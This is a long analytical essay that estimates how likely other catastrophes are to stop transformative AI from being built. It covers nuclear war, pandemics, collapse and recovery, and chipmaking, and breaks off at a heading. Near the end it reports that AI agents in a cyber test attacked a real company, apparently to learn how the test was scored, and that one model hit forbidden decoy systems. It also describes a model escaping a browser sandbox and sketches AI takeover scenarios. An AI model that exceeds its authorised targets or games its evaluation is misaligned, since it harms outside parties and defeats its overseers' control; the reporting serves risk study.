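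He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for work on arms control. His original figure was low partly because no known scientific pathway led from a war with existing arsenals to extinction, but he now expected arsenals to grow. Models of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, differ widely in how severe they predict it would be. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one estimate of more than five billion deaths after a war between the United States and Russia, which would leave about three billion people alive, and another model that predicts much less smoke.

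Progress on pandemic risk was mixed. Companies produced several Covid vaccines within a year, although experts had expected it to take at least a couple of years. But governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and some laboratories continued to make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is also his most disputed figure for a cause other than AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report one assessment that engineered pathogens are extremely unlikely to kill everyone, and note that a critic of Ord considers his estimate too high. To cause extinction, a pathogen would have to reach nearly everyone, including people in remote places, and kill or sterilize almost all of them.

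### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast extinction risks and try to persuade one another. About half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and the rest were experts. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%, with extinction defined as the population falling below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, broke down the superforecasters' answers by cause and compared them with Toby Ord's.

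| Cause | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| AI | 0.38% | 10% |
| All causes | 1% | 16.7% |

Most of the extinction risk from AI does not count as a competing risk, because it would come after transformative AI is built. When the institute told superforecasters to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, their median estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction before 2100 rose more than fourfold.

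The risk from causes other than AI is hard to isolate from the total. The four other causes in the superforecasters' column add up to 0.09%, but subtracting AI from the total leaves 0.62%. Forecasters estimated the total separately, and medians of separate estimates need not add up. The total may also include dangers that the tournament did not ask about. Subtracting the AI specialists' 3% for AI from the experts' total leaves about 3%, but this figure is even rougher because the two medians come from different groups.

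The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 13 specialists gave a median estimate of 0.55% for the chance of human extinction from nuclear war, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. The two groups were closer on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, at 8% and 4%, so they probably disagreed more about nuclear winter than about war. Forecasters discussed the pathogen questions less. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the institute asked those questions in a separate survey, outside the main tournament, for fear of spreading dangerous information.

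In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), four months of argument changed few minds, although participants could earn money by persuading others. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. Participants who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook as well as the evidence on each danger.

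Nobody will know for decades whether the superforecasters or the experts were right. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risks, but Hadshar notes that superforecasters may have predicted one another well because they are a small group who often talk to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. This removes one reason to prefer the superforecasters' 1% to the experts' 6%, though accuracy over three years is weak evidence about forecasts for 2100.

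### Yearly hazards and the chance of never

If the probability of extinction over n years is p, the constant yearly hazard is −ln(1 − p)/n. When p is small, this is approximately p/n, so 1% a century is about 0.01% a year. The tournament's forecasts covered about 78 years, so the superforecasters' total of 1% is about 0.013% a year.

The next table shows the pre-empted share, h_stop / (h_AI + h_stop), for four estimates of non-AI risk, assuming that transformative AI is possible and that nothing else could stop it. The last row combines Ord's figures for every cause except AI, as listed in McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). These include 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks and 1 in 50 for other human-made risks.

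| Estimate | Risk | Yearly hazard | Never, if AI takes 20 years on average | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, four causes added up | 0.09% by 2100 | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters, total minus AI | 0.62% by 2100 | 0.008% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Experts, total minus AI | 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 0.8% | 3.8% | 16.7% |
| Ord, all causes except AI | 8.7% in 100 years | 0.09% | 1.8% | 8.3% | 31.0% |

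If transformative AI is likely within a few decades, extinction from other causes adds less than two percentage points to the probability that it is never built, even on Ord's figures, which also include existential catastrophes other than extinction. If AI is centuries away, the increase could be anything from negligible to nearly a third. Natural causes matter only over far longer periods. At the upper limit of 1 in 87,000 a year, natural extinction would have a 10% chance of preventing AI only if the average wait for AI were nearly 10,000 years.

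The 500-year column is the least reliable because it assumes today's hazard lasts for centuries. Using Ord's figures, McAleese estimates that the risk from dangers such as nuclear war and asteroids, which accumulates over time, is about 0.003% a year, so even a 1,000-year delay would add only about 3 percentage points. Nearly all the non-AI risk in Ord's figures comes from new technologies such as engineered pathogens. If people learned to control those technologies, the hazard could fall sharply after a dangerous century, but further inventions could keep it high.

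Estimates of extinction risk over a century can also misstate the yearly risk before AI arrives. A forecaster who expects transformative AI in 2040 may think that most of the century's pandemic risk comes afterwards, when AI has made pathogens easier to design, and so cannot prevent AI from being built. Another may expect AI to protect people from pandemics and asteroids, so that most of the century's risk falls before it arrives and the yearly risk in that period is higher than the century's average. In both cases, the relevant figure is the yearly risk before AI arrives.

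### Probabilities that nobody has measured

A critic could object that most of these figures are guesses stated too precisely. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback is slow and short-term events that indicate long-term risk are hard to find. Published estimates of nuclear risk over roughly a century range from 0.005% to 1.58%, a factor of about 300, although they define the outcome slightly differently. Ord and the superforecasters differ by a similar factor on engineered pathogens.

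The answer format can matter even more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, people who expressed extinction risks as odds, such as 1 in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already considered the subject, but the tournament did not test this.

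*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are not completely objective and should convey only the right order of magnitude. One reply to the critic is that leaving extinction out of a forecast amounts to guessing that the risk is zero. Zero is hard to defend for nuclear war. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recall that President Kennedy put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, Kennedy's odds imply an extinction risk of at least 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' most cautious upper limit on the annual risk from all natural causes. The "one in 1,000" is an assumption, but a critic who prefers zero has to argue that no such war could kill everyone.

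The uncertainty matters less the sooner AI is likely to arrive. If the average wait is 20 years, extinction would come before AI in 10% of futures only if its hazard were about 0.56% a year, or 43% a century. That is six times the highest hazard in the table. A forecaster who expects AI soon can therefore treat the chance that extinction comes first as small without settling the dispute about engineered pathogens.

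If transformative AI takes an average of 100 years to arrive, the dispute over the annual risk of extinction matters, and a forecaster should average over the competing estimates rather than pick the most plausible one. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.001% a year and a 10% chance that it is 0.09%. Extinction would come before transformative AI in 0.1% of cases at the lower risk and 8.3% at the higher, for a weighted average of about 0.9%. That is nine times the figure for the lower risk alone, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely estimate.

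## Whether a collapsed civilization would rebuild and reach advanced AI

In the four-state model, civilizational collapse prevents transformative AI only if people never recover from it. The model's recovery rate was an assumption, and there is little historical evidence for a better estimate because no collapse has been global. Sabin Roman's *Theories and Models* starts from the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition, in which a society collapses when it quickly loses much of its social and political complexity. The fall of the Western Roman Empire fits this definition, but most of the world's societies survived it.

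The kind of collapse relevant to AI is much larger. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether a collapse could cause human extinction, defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport, communications and government for more than six months.

Past disasters suggest that people rebuild, though sometimes slowly. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and Europe's population recovered within two centuries, according to A Happier World, a video series that summarized a book on the subject. Rome did not regain its ancient peak population until the 1930s. But no known disaster has killed more than a fifth of humanity, so the survivors always had neighbours with working farms, workshops and trade.

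Luke Kemp, in *Are We on the Road to Civilization Collapse?*, warns against taking comfort from this record. He compares civilization to a ladder whose rungs fall away as people climb, so that a fall from high enough is fatal. People who depend on supermarkets have forgotten how to farm, so a collapse would leave them much worse off than it left Roman villagers. The comparison fits cities, but probably one to two billion people still live by subsistence farming, so some countries have kept the skills that others have lost.

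For AI to arrive after a global collapse, some people must survive and farm, and their descendants must rebuild industry, learn to make advanced chips and want to build AI.

### Who would survive

Rodriguez considered three catastrophes and judged how likely each was to lead to extinction within about a generation.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
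| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, with biological weapons as well | Fairly unlikely |

These are her best guesses, and she spent only an hour or two on some of the questions behind them.

The first catastrophe might not cause a collapse. One commenter on her analysis pointed out that if a pandemic killed half of humanity, food stocks per person would double, and the survivors could abandon the worse half of the farmland and oil wells. Food and energy make up only about 15% of the world economy, so there would be plenty of spare workers.

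After a collapse, survivors would at first live on what was left in shops, warehouses and grain stores. Rodriguez estimates that these supplies would feed billions of people for a year at most, but a much smaller population for a decade or more. She expects people to fight over the supplies until the population falls to a level the land could feed. The land could feed about 10 million hunter-gatherers with very simple tools, or perhaps as many as three billion skilled subsistence farmers.

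Many city dwellers would not learn to survive fast enough. In the nineteenth century, more than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit thrived, because they did not know how to hunt there. However, the expedition had no survival manual. Rodriguez searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that several lost expeditions had lacked and found nearly all of it.

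Her main argument depends on the number of separate groups that survive. A population probably needs between 100 and 1,000 people to remain genetically healthy. Suppose the 800,000 survivors of the worst catastrophe lived in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all the groups died out would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people lived in 80 groups of 10,000, each with the same 99% risk, the chance would be about 45%.

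The 1 in 3,000 figure depends on the groups' fates being independent. If there were a 5% chance of a disaster that wiped out every group, such as a global harvest failure, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. Rodriguez accepts that linked fates would raise the risk, and is more worried about survivors all ending up in one region, such as part of Australia. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

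### Famine after a nuclear war

ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would kill five billion people. The estimate comes from simulations of six wars. The modellers first calculated how soot from burning cities would change sunlight, temperature and rainfall. They fed the results into models of fisheries and of four crops (maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat), then worked out how many people each country could feed once its stored food was gone. They assumed that countries stopped trading food, that each country distributed its own food to keep as many people alive as possible, and that people ate half of the grain that now goes to livestock.

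| War | Soot, million tonnes | Fall in crop calories | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 5 | 7% | 0.3 billion |
| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons | 47 | Up to 50% | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 | About 90% at worst | 5.3 billion |

The calculation used the 2010 population of the countries covered, 6.7 billion. In the largest war, the explosions would kill another 360 million people, leaving about one billion. That is close to the 800 million survivors in the second of Rodriguez's catastrophes.

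The climate would take about a decade to recover from a nuclear war, but the effects would be uneven. Australia's wheat harvest would change little or even grow, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries. The modellers left out radiation, wrecked ports and fuel shortages, all of which would make famine worse. Famine would be milder if other modellers, who predict much less smoke, are right.

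Researchers have also studied how people could eat in such conditions. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023) looks for crops that could feed New Zealand if all its trade ended, even with Australia. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* shows that balanced diets are possible with foods suited to reduced sunlight, but notes great uncertainty about how much industry and trade would survive to supply them. These plans could save hundreds of millions of lives, but they matter less to the probability that AI is never built, because a population of one billion is far above the level at which extinction becomes likely.

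### Farming began many times, industry once

People in several regions began farming independently, within a few thousand years of one another, after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago. The leading explanation is that crops needed a stable and mild climate. If so, survivors who forgot how to farm would probably work it out again, and they would start with plants improved over millennia of farming. In an unfinished draft on technological stagnation written in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez expects farming to return within years if the climate allows it.

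She has since become more pessimistic, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to current levels. She also warns that parts of the draft are probably substantially wrong.

The industrial revolution is harder to interpret because it happened only once. It may have needed a rare combination of conditions, such as Britain's cheap coal, high wages and culture of invention. But it also spread quickly through a world already linked by trade, so no isolated society was left to industrialize on its own. Some historians think other societies came close to industrializing. Under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), China had blast furnaces, water-powered textile machinery and movable-type printing, and its population and iron production grew rapidly before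 progress stalled in the thirteenth century.

Rodriguez roughly estimates how long a farming society would take to industrialize by assuming that its chance of doing so is the same every year. In her central case, the average wait is 10,000 years. Her pessimistic case assumes that only one history in ten would have produced an industrial revolution as early as Britain's, which makes the average wait 90,000 years. She then estimates how much faster or slower a second attempt would go.

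| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover tools and materials | × 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Books and surviving knowledge | × 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth, thanks to hygiene and basic medicine | × 1.1 to 3 |
| Inherited institutions and values, including the scientific method | × 5 to 10 |
| Distrust of technology | × 0.9 to 1 |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster. The central estimate of the wait falls to between 100 and 3,700 years, and the pessimistic one to between 1,000 and 33,000 years. But institutions contribute most of the gain, and Rodriguez calls the estimate of their effect very speculative. Without them, the multiplier is roughly 0.5 to 9, so recovery could be slower than the first industrial revolution.

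She also calculates the chance that industry returns before a natural disaster kills everyone. If the annual risk of natural extinction is 1 in 870,000, the upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from the record of the genus *Homo*, the chance is at least 97% even in the pessimistic case. If the risk is 1 in 87,000, their upper limit for our species alone, and industry takes an average of 33,000 years to return, the chance is only 72.5%. All these figures assume that industry returns eventually if people survive long enough, which would be false if a shortage of fuel or metal made it impossible.

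### Coal, charcoal and scrap

According to A Happier World's summary of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future*, a catastrophe that killed 99% of people would leave 80 million, who would probably recover, though it might take centuries. Renewable energy would be hard to recreate at first, so they would have to burn fossil fuels. Easily accessible coal is disappearing, and without it they would struggle badly to industrialize.

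Rodriguez thinks enough coal remains for at least one recovery. The North Antelope Rochelle Mine in the United States, the world's largest coal mine, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as Great Britain did in 1850. It is a surface mine, so survivors would not need to dig deep shafts. Its 2018 output would give 80 million people about 1.25 tons each, roughly half the 2.4 tons a head that Britain produced in 1850, when it had some 21 million people. The mine could therefore support a modest start to industry. However, all the coal is in one place, and survivors without modern excavators would extract it far more slowly.

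Survivors could replace some of the coal with wood and wind. Rodriguez draws on *The Knowledge*, researcher Lewis Dartnell's guide to restarting civilization. Charcoal burns hotter than coal and is made from trees, which grow back. Europeans ran vehicles on gas from burning wood during the world wars. A traditional windmill fitted with a generator produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours in a year.

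That is about enough for one person to live as Europeans do now, since the average European uses 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year. Windmills of this kind would not power a modern economy, and charcoal would compete with food for land. But at first the survivors would need only enough energy to smelt metal and build better generators, and dams could then supply much more. A lack of coal therefore seems more likely to slow industry than to rule it out.

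Metals are less of a problem, at least after a first collapse. Most of the iron and copper ever mined is still in buildings, cables and vehicles, in a purer form than ore. In the 1980s, a machinist built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. A salvaged precision screw could save even more time, because craftsmen originally needed two or three centuries of small improvements to make one accurately. Miners have already taken most of the easily accessible sulfur, but chemists can extract it from pyrite, a common mineral.

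### What books cannot teach

The world has about 2.6 million libraries. Rodriguez counts roughly 80,000 in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper lasts for centuries. After the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked the university librarian about burying microfilm copies of essential works around the country. The librarian estimated that 500,000 volumes would be enough, but they dropped the plan, partly because libraries in university towns would probably survive anyway.

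People have lost useful skills even with examples in front of them. The inhabitants of one group of Pacific islands forgot how to build seaworthy canoes, and builders mostly forgot how to make concrete after the fall of Rome, although the Pantheon was still standing. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills because most pupils end up a little worse than their teacher, and a small group has fewer pupils who surpass the teacher and make up for the loss.

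Books would have helped with making canoes and concrete. They would also teach survivors that germs cause disease and that a magnet spinning inside a coil of wire produces electricity. They are much less useful for skills that experts learn mainly by working beside other experts, such as making advanced computer chips.

### Making chips again

Silicon is among the most common elements in the Earth's crust, so a shortage of the main raw material is unlikely to be the obstacle. Chips are hard to make because manufacturers must purify the silicon to an extreme degree, print patterns far too small to see, and repeat hundreds of steps with almost no mistakes. Firms in many countries specialize in different parts of this work. Rodriguez gives chipmaking as an example of hyper-specialization, in which the failure of one factory can stop all production. After a global collapse, survivors would therefore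 probably have to start with simpler chips and improve them, as engineers did the first time.

Neither of her analyses estimates how many people a chip industry needs. American engineers made the first integrated circuits at the end of the 1950s, when the United States had fewer than 180 million people and traded with much of the world. Today's best chips depend on suppliers in countries with a combined population several times larger. Populations of these sizes have been enough, but the minimum could be smaller.

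Whether a rebuilt society could reach advanced AI depends partly on its population and the share of its workers it can spare to make chips. As a rough calculation, suppose that a modern chip industry, including its suppliers, needs one million specialists and that half of all people work. An industrial society that could spare one worker in 200 would need 400 million people, while one that could spare only one in 1,000 would need two billion.

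Ten million survivors growing by 1% a year would reach 400 million in about 370 years and two billion in about 530. A fivefold error in the minimum population needed to make advanced chips would therefore change the date when they could be made again by only about 160 years, if the population kept growing. If it settled permanently below that minimum, advanced chips might never return.

Wealth per person matters as well as population. Ten million people who each produce $2,000 a year could not build a $20 billion chip plant, because it would take their entire annual output. The same plant would take 0.5% of the annual output of 400 million people who each produce $10,000, so they could build several.

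The rebuilders could develop advanced chips gradually. Early chips were useful in missiles, calculators and telephones, so sales of each generation paid for work on the next. The rebuilders would also know that advanced chips were possible and roughly how they worked, which the first engineers did not. But a smaller or poorer world might stop improving chips long before they were good enough for transformative AI. Nobody knows how much computing power that requires, so this step is much more uncertain than the return of farming.

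### Whether the survivors would want AI

People who blamed technology for the catastrophe might refuse to rebuild it, but Rodriguez finds it implausible that this would be a permanent obstacle. Every surviving group would have to keep refusing for centuries, even though any group that changed its mind would gain better harvests, medicine and weapons. She notes that 26 countries have banned genetically modified foods but that others still grow them. Enforcing a worldwide ban would take surveillance and weapons that a society without advanced technology would not have.

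Her argument is weaker for AI, because the rebuilders could refuse AI and still keep their tractors and antibiotics. By the time they could build AI, they would also have the means to enforce a ban. Governments today face the same question of whether such a ban could last.

Survivors might also prefer a simpler life. Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* covers more than 440 societies over 5,000 years, according to *Are the End Times upon us?*, a blog post by the campaign group Population Connection. *The People's History of Collapse*, a review of the book, highlights his question of whether collapse is always a disaster for ordinary people. Written records come mostly from elites, who had the most to lose. Farmers who were better off without an empire would have had little reason to restore one. But to prevent AI, a preference for a simpler life would have to be as universal and lasting as a refusal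 of technology would.

### Collapsing more than once

A rebuilt civilization could collapse again before it built AI. Let c be the chance that a civilization collapses before building AI, and q the chance that the survivors eventually recover. If every recovery returns the world to the same starting point, the probability P that AI never arrives is

P = c × [(1 − q) + qP], which gives P = c(1 − q) / (1 − cq)

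Suppose, for illustration, that after a collapse the chance is 98% that enough people survive, 99% that farming continues or returns, 90% that industry returns, 95% that advanced chips return, and 97% that somebody then wants AI. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplied together, they give a q of about 80%. The next table compares a single collapse with repeated ones. In the last column, depletion reduces the chance of recovery from 80% after the first collapse to 50% after the second and zero after the third.

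| Chance of collapse before AI (c) | AI never arrives: one collapse possible | Repeated, 80% recovery each time | Repeated, recovery gets harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 25.0% |

Repeated collapse matters a great deal if AI is so far away that a civilization is as likely to collapse as to build it, but hardly at all if AI would usually come before the first collapse. Resource depletion makes the difference larger, because each civilization would burn more of the accessible coal and more of the scrap would rust. Rodriguez thinks there are enough natural resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but she is much less sure about many times.

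The chance of another collapse could also change after the first. Haydn Belfield wrote a chapter on recovery and existential risk for the collection *How Worlds Collapse*. He summarizes it in a comment on the video script, writing that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though neither can be ruled out. He thinks it is more important to ask which political and ethical systems would dominate the rebuilt world, because they could be much worse for future progress than today's.

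If the successors were warlike dictatorships, for example, the chance of collapse in each later period might be 30% instead of 10%. With q still at 80%, the chance that AI never arrives would rise from 2.2% to 2.6%. The increase is small because these successors exist only in the 8% of futures where civilization has already collapsed and recovered. In those futures, the chance that AI never arrives would be 7.9%.

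## Catastrophes caused by AI that is not yet transformative

AI that is not yet transformative could contribute to a catastrophe, and if humanity never recovered, people would never build transformative AI. Extinction caused by transformative AI is a different risk, because the technology would already exist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways weaker AI could contribute to a catastrophe. It could increase humanity's destructive power, for example by helping someone design a pathogen, or make people more likely to use the destructive power they already have, for example by giving a general a false warning of attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists misuse and war between great powers as core risks, separate from the loss of human control over AI.

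In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic if it affects about 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if recovery is impossible. A recoverable catastrophe would mostly delay transformative AI, though it could also change how governments treat the technology.

### Has AI arrived if it ends civilization?

Suppose that in 2035 a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a pathogen that kills everyone. The system could not have run a shop or done most office jobs. Whether transformative AI arrived in this future depends on how the term is defined.

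*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) calls a technology transformative if it could cause "practically irreversible change", which no motivated group could undo, and distinguishes three levels. At the lowest, the change is mostly confined to one domain, as when nuclear weapons changed warfare. At the middle level, it reaches most important aspects of life, as electricity did. At the highest, it also radically alters measures of human progress and well-being, as the industrial revolution did. The terrorists' system would belong at the highest level, because extinction is irreversible, affects every aspect of life and could hardly be more extreme. It would have qualified even before anyone released the pathogen, because the definition covers potential impact and no level requires human-level ability.

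Other definitions depend on what work AI can do. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, concerns AI that replaces people in at least half of all economically useful work. The terrorists' system would fall far short of that. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who require AI to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, point out that designing something to wipe out life is not an economically useful task. It also needs doing only once, so the cost hardly matters.

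| Future | Definition by impact | Definition by work |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs a pathogen that kills everyone | Arrived | Never |
| A chatbot saves the makers of such a pathogen a few weeks | Arguable | Never |
| AI-written malware causes a collapse, and people rebuild and automate most work 300 years later | Arguable | Arrived, 300 years late |
| AI that can do most work escapes control and kills everyone | Arrived | Arrived |

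In the hypothetical 100 futures, transformative AI arrives in 82, is impossible in 10, and is possible but permanently stopped in 8. Suppose that in 2 of those 8, the stop is a pathogen designed by weak AI. A forecaster who defines transformative AI by the work it can do counts 82 arrivals and 18 futures without it. A forecaster who defines it by impact counts the 2 pathogen futures as arrivals, which gives 84 and 16. Adding the second forecaster's 84 arrivals to the first's 18 futures without transformative AI would count the pathogen futures twice, for a total of 102.

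Defining transformative AI by capability is better than defining it by impact for estimating the chance that people never build it. Under an impact definition, the probability of "arrival" rises as the world becomes more dangerous, which would mislead anyone using the forecast to plan for pensions or research. The forecaster would also have to decide how much AI contributed to each disaster. Under a capability definition, a pathogen that ends civilization is a competing event whether or not its makers used AI. The disadvantage is that the headline figure no longer shows that weak AI can have enormous effects, which was Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's main point. A forecaster can fix this by separately reporting the futures in which weak AI causes a catastrophe, so that readers who prefer the impact definition can count them as arrivals.

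### What extinction would require

Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* describes a study at RAND, an American research organization. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find one involving nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change.

They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Ordinary climate change would also leave some places habitable. But a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Pathogens were also a plausible threat, because a combination of them might kill nearly everyone if somebody also reached the communities that had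 isolated themselves.

Vermeer's team thought that an AI could cause extinction only if it adopted extinction as an objective, gained control of the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding its actions, and kept operating after society collapsed. The Existential Risk Observatory replied that extinction would be easy for an AI that had already taken control, because it could order some people to kill others and would have billions of years to finish.

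This disagreement matters less than it might seem to the chance that transformative AI is never built. An AI that could seize control of the world and maintain itself without people could almost certainly do most human work, so transformative AI would already have arrived. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly distinguishes accidents and misuse, such as AI that helps people make lethal pathogens, from AI that pursues its own goals against human interests. Scenarios of the second kind typically assume AGI or something more powerful.

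Weaker AI depends on people to run its power stations and replace its chips. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzes the arguments behind opposing opinions on AI risk, includes one speaker's claim that such an AI would stop working if civilization collapsed, while some people would survive. This is a good reason to think that weaker AI acting alone would cause a collapse at worst. But the argument does not apply to people who deliberately use weaker AI to cause extinction, since they could choose the objective, obtain the materials and conceal the plan themselves. They would still have to reach every isolated community after society had begun to fail.

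### Engineered pandemics

Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected its coming models to increase the risk of biological weapons, especially from people with little or no scientific training. That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

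The main measure was whether participants completed three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group did somewhat better on smaller steps, and 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked were reached by more people with AI than without it. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

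The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It provides little evidence about how much AI helps experts or about the models of 2026, which are much stronger.

Developers' own assessments cover newer models. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same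 protections as Opus 5.

Anthropic came closest to reporting that a model had reached CB-2 in June. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) judged that Mythos 5 had not reached that threshold, but said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra remained at "High" for biology and chemistry, one level below "Critical".

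Known weapons could kill many people, but no known disease has come close to ending civilization everywhere. The danger of extinction or permanent collapse comes mainly from new pathogens, and AI developers judge that their models have not yet crossed the thresholds they set for these. The well-resourced groups that Anthropic worries about may also have less reason to attack. *Why They Disagree* includes the argument that capable actors avoid biological weapons because they could not protect themselves and because treaties ban such weapons. That argument is weaker for a group that wants everyone dead, or for a state whose laboratory has an accident.

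### Cyberattacks and agents that exceed their orders

The evidence of dangerous ability is stronger for cyberattacks. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control of it.

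AI agents can do damage that nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

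The company later gave two models some of the hardest tasks from the same test, along with decoy systems they were not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without those safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. That is an improvement, though a developer's own test cannot show how Astra would behave in other settings.

The July incident was a breach of one company, which is very far from a global collapse. To cause a collapse, attackers would have to keep most of the world's essential services out of action for months while engineers everywhere tried to restore them. Grey and Segerie give a smaller example, in which malware written by AI cripples one country's banks or infrastructure. A cyberattack could do enormous harm and delay transformative AI, but it would be very unlikely to prevent it for good, because people would still have their farms, tools and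 technical knowledge. An attack would be more dangerous if it disrupted the military systems that warn of a nuclear attack.

### Errors in military decisions

An AI with only narrow abilities could start a nuclear war by mistaking a training exercise for an attack. The number of weapons limits the damage such an error could do, and Vermeer's team concluded that existing arsenals would probably not cause extinction. AI therefore raises the probability of a nuclear war more than it raises the war's death toll.

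Forecasters should check whether their estimate of nuclear risk already includes wars started by AI errors. If one nuclear war in ten began that way, adding a separate risk for them to an estimate that covers all nuclear wars would count them twice. Similarly, Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 over a century for engineered pandemics covers pathogens made with or without AI, so a forecaster who uses it should not add a separate risk for AI-assisted pandemics.

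### A danger that grows until AI arrives

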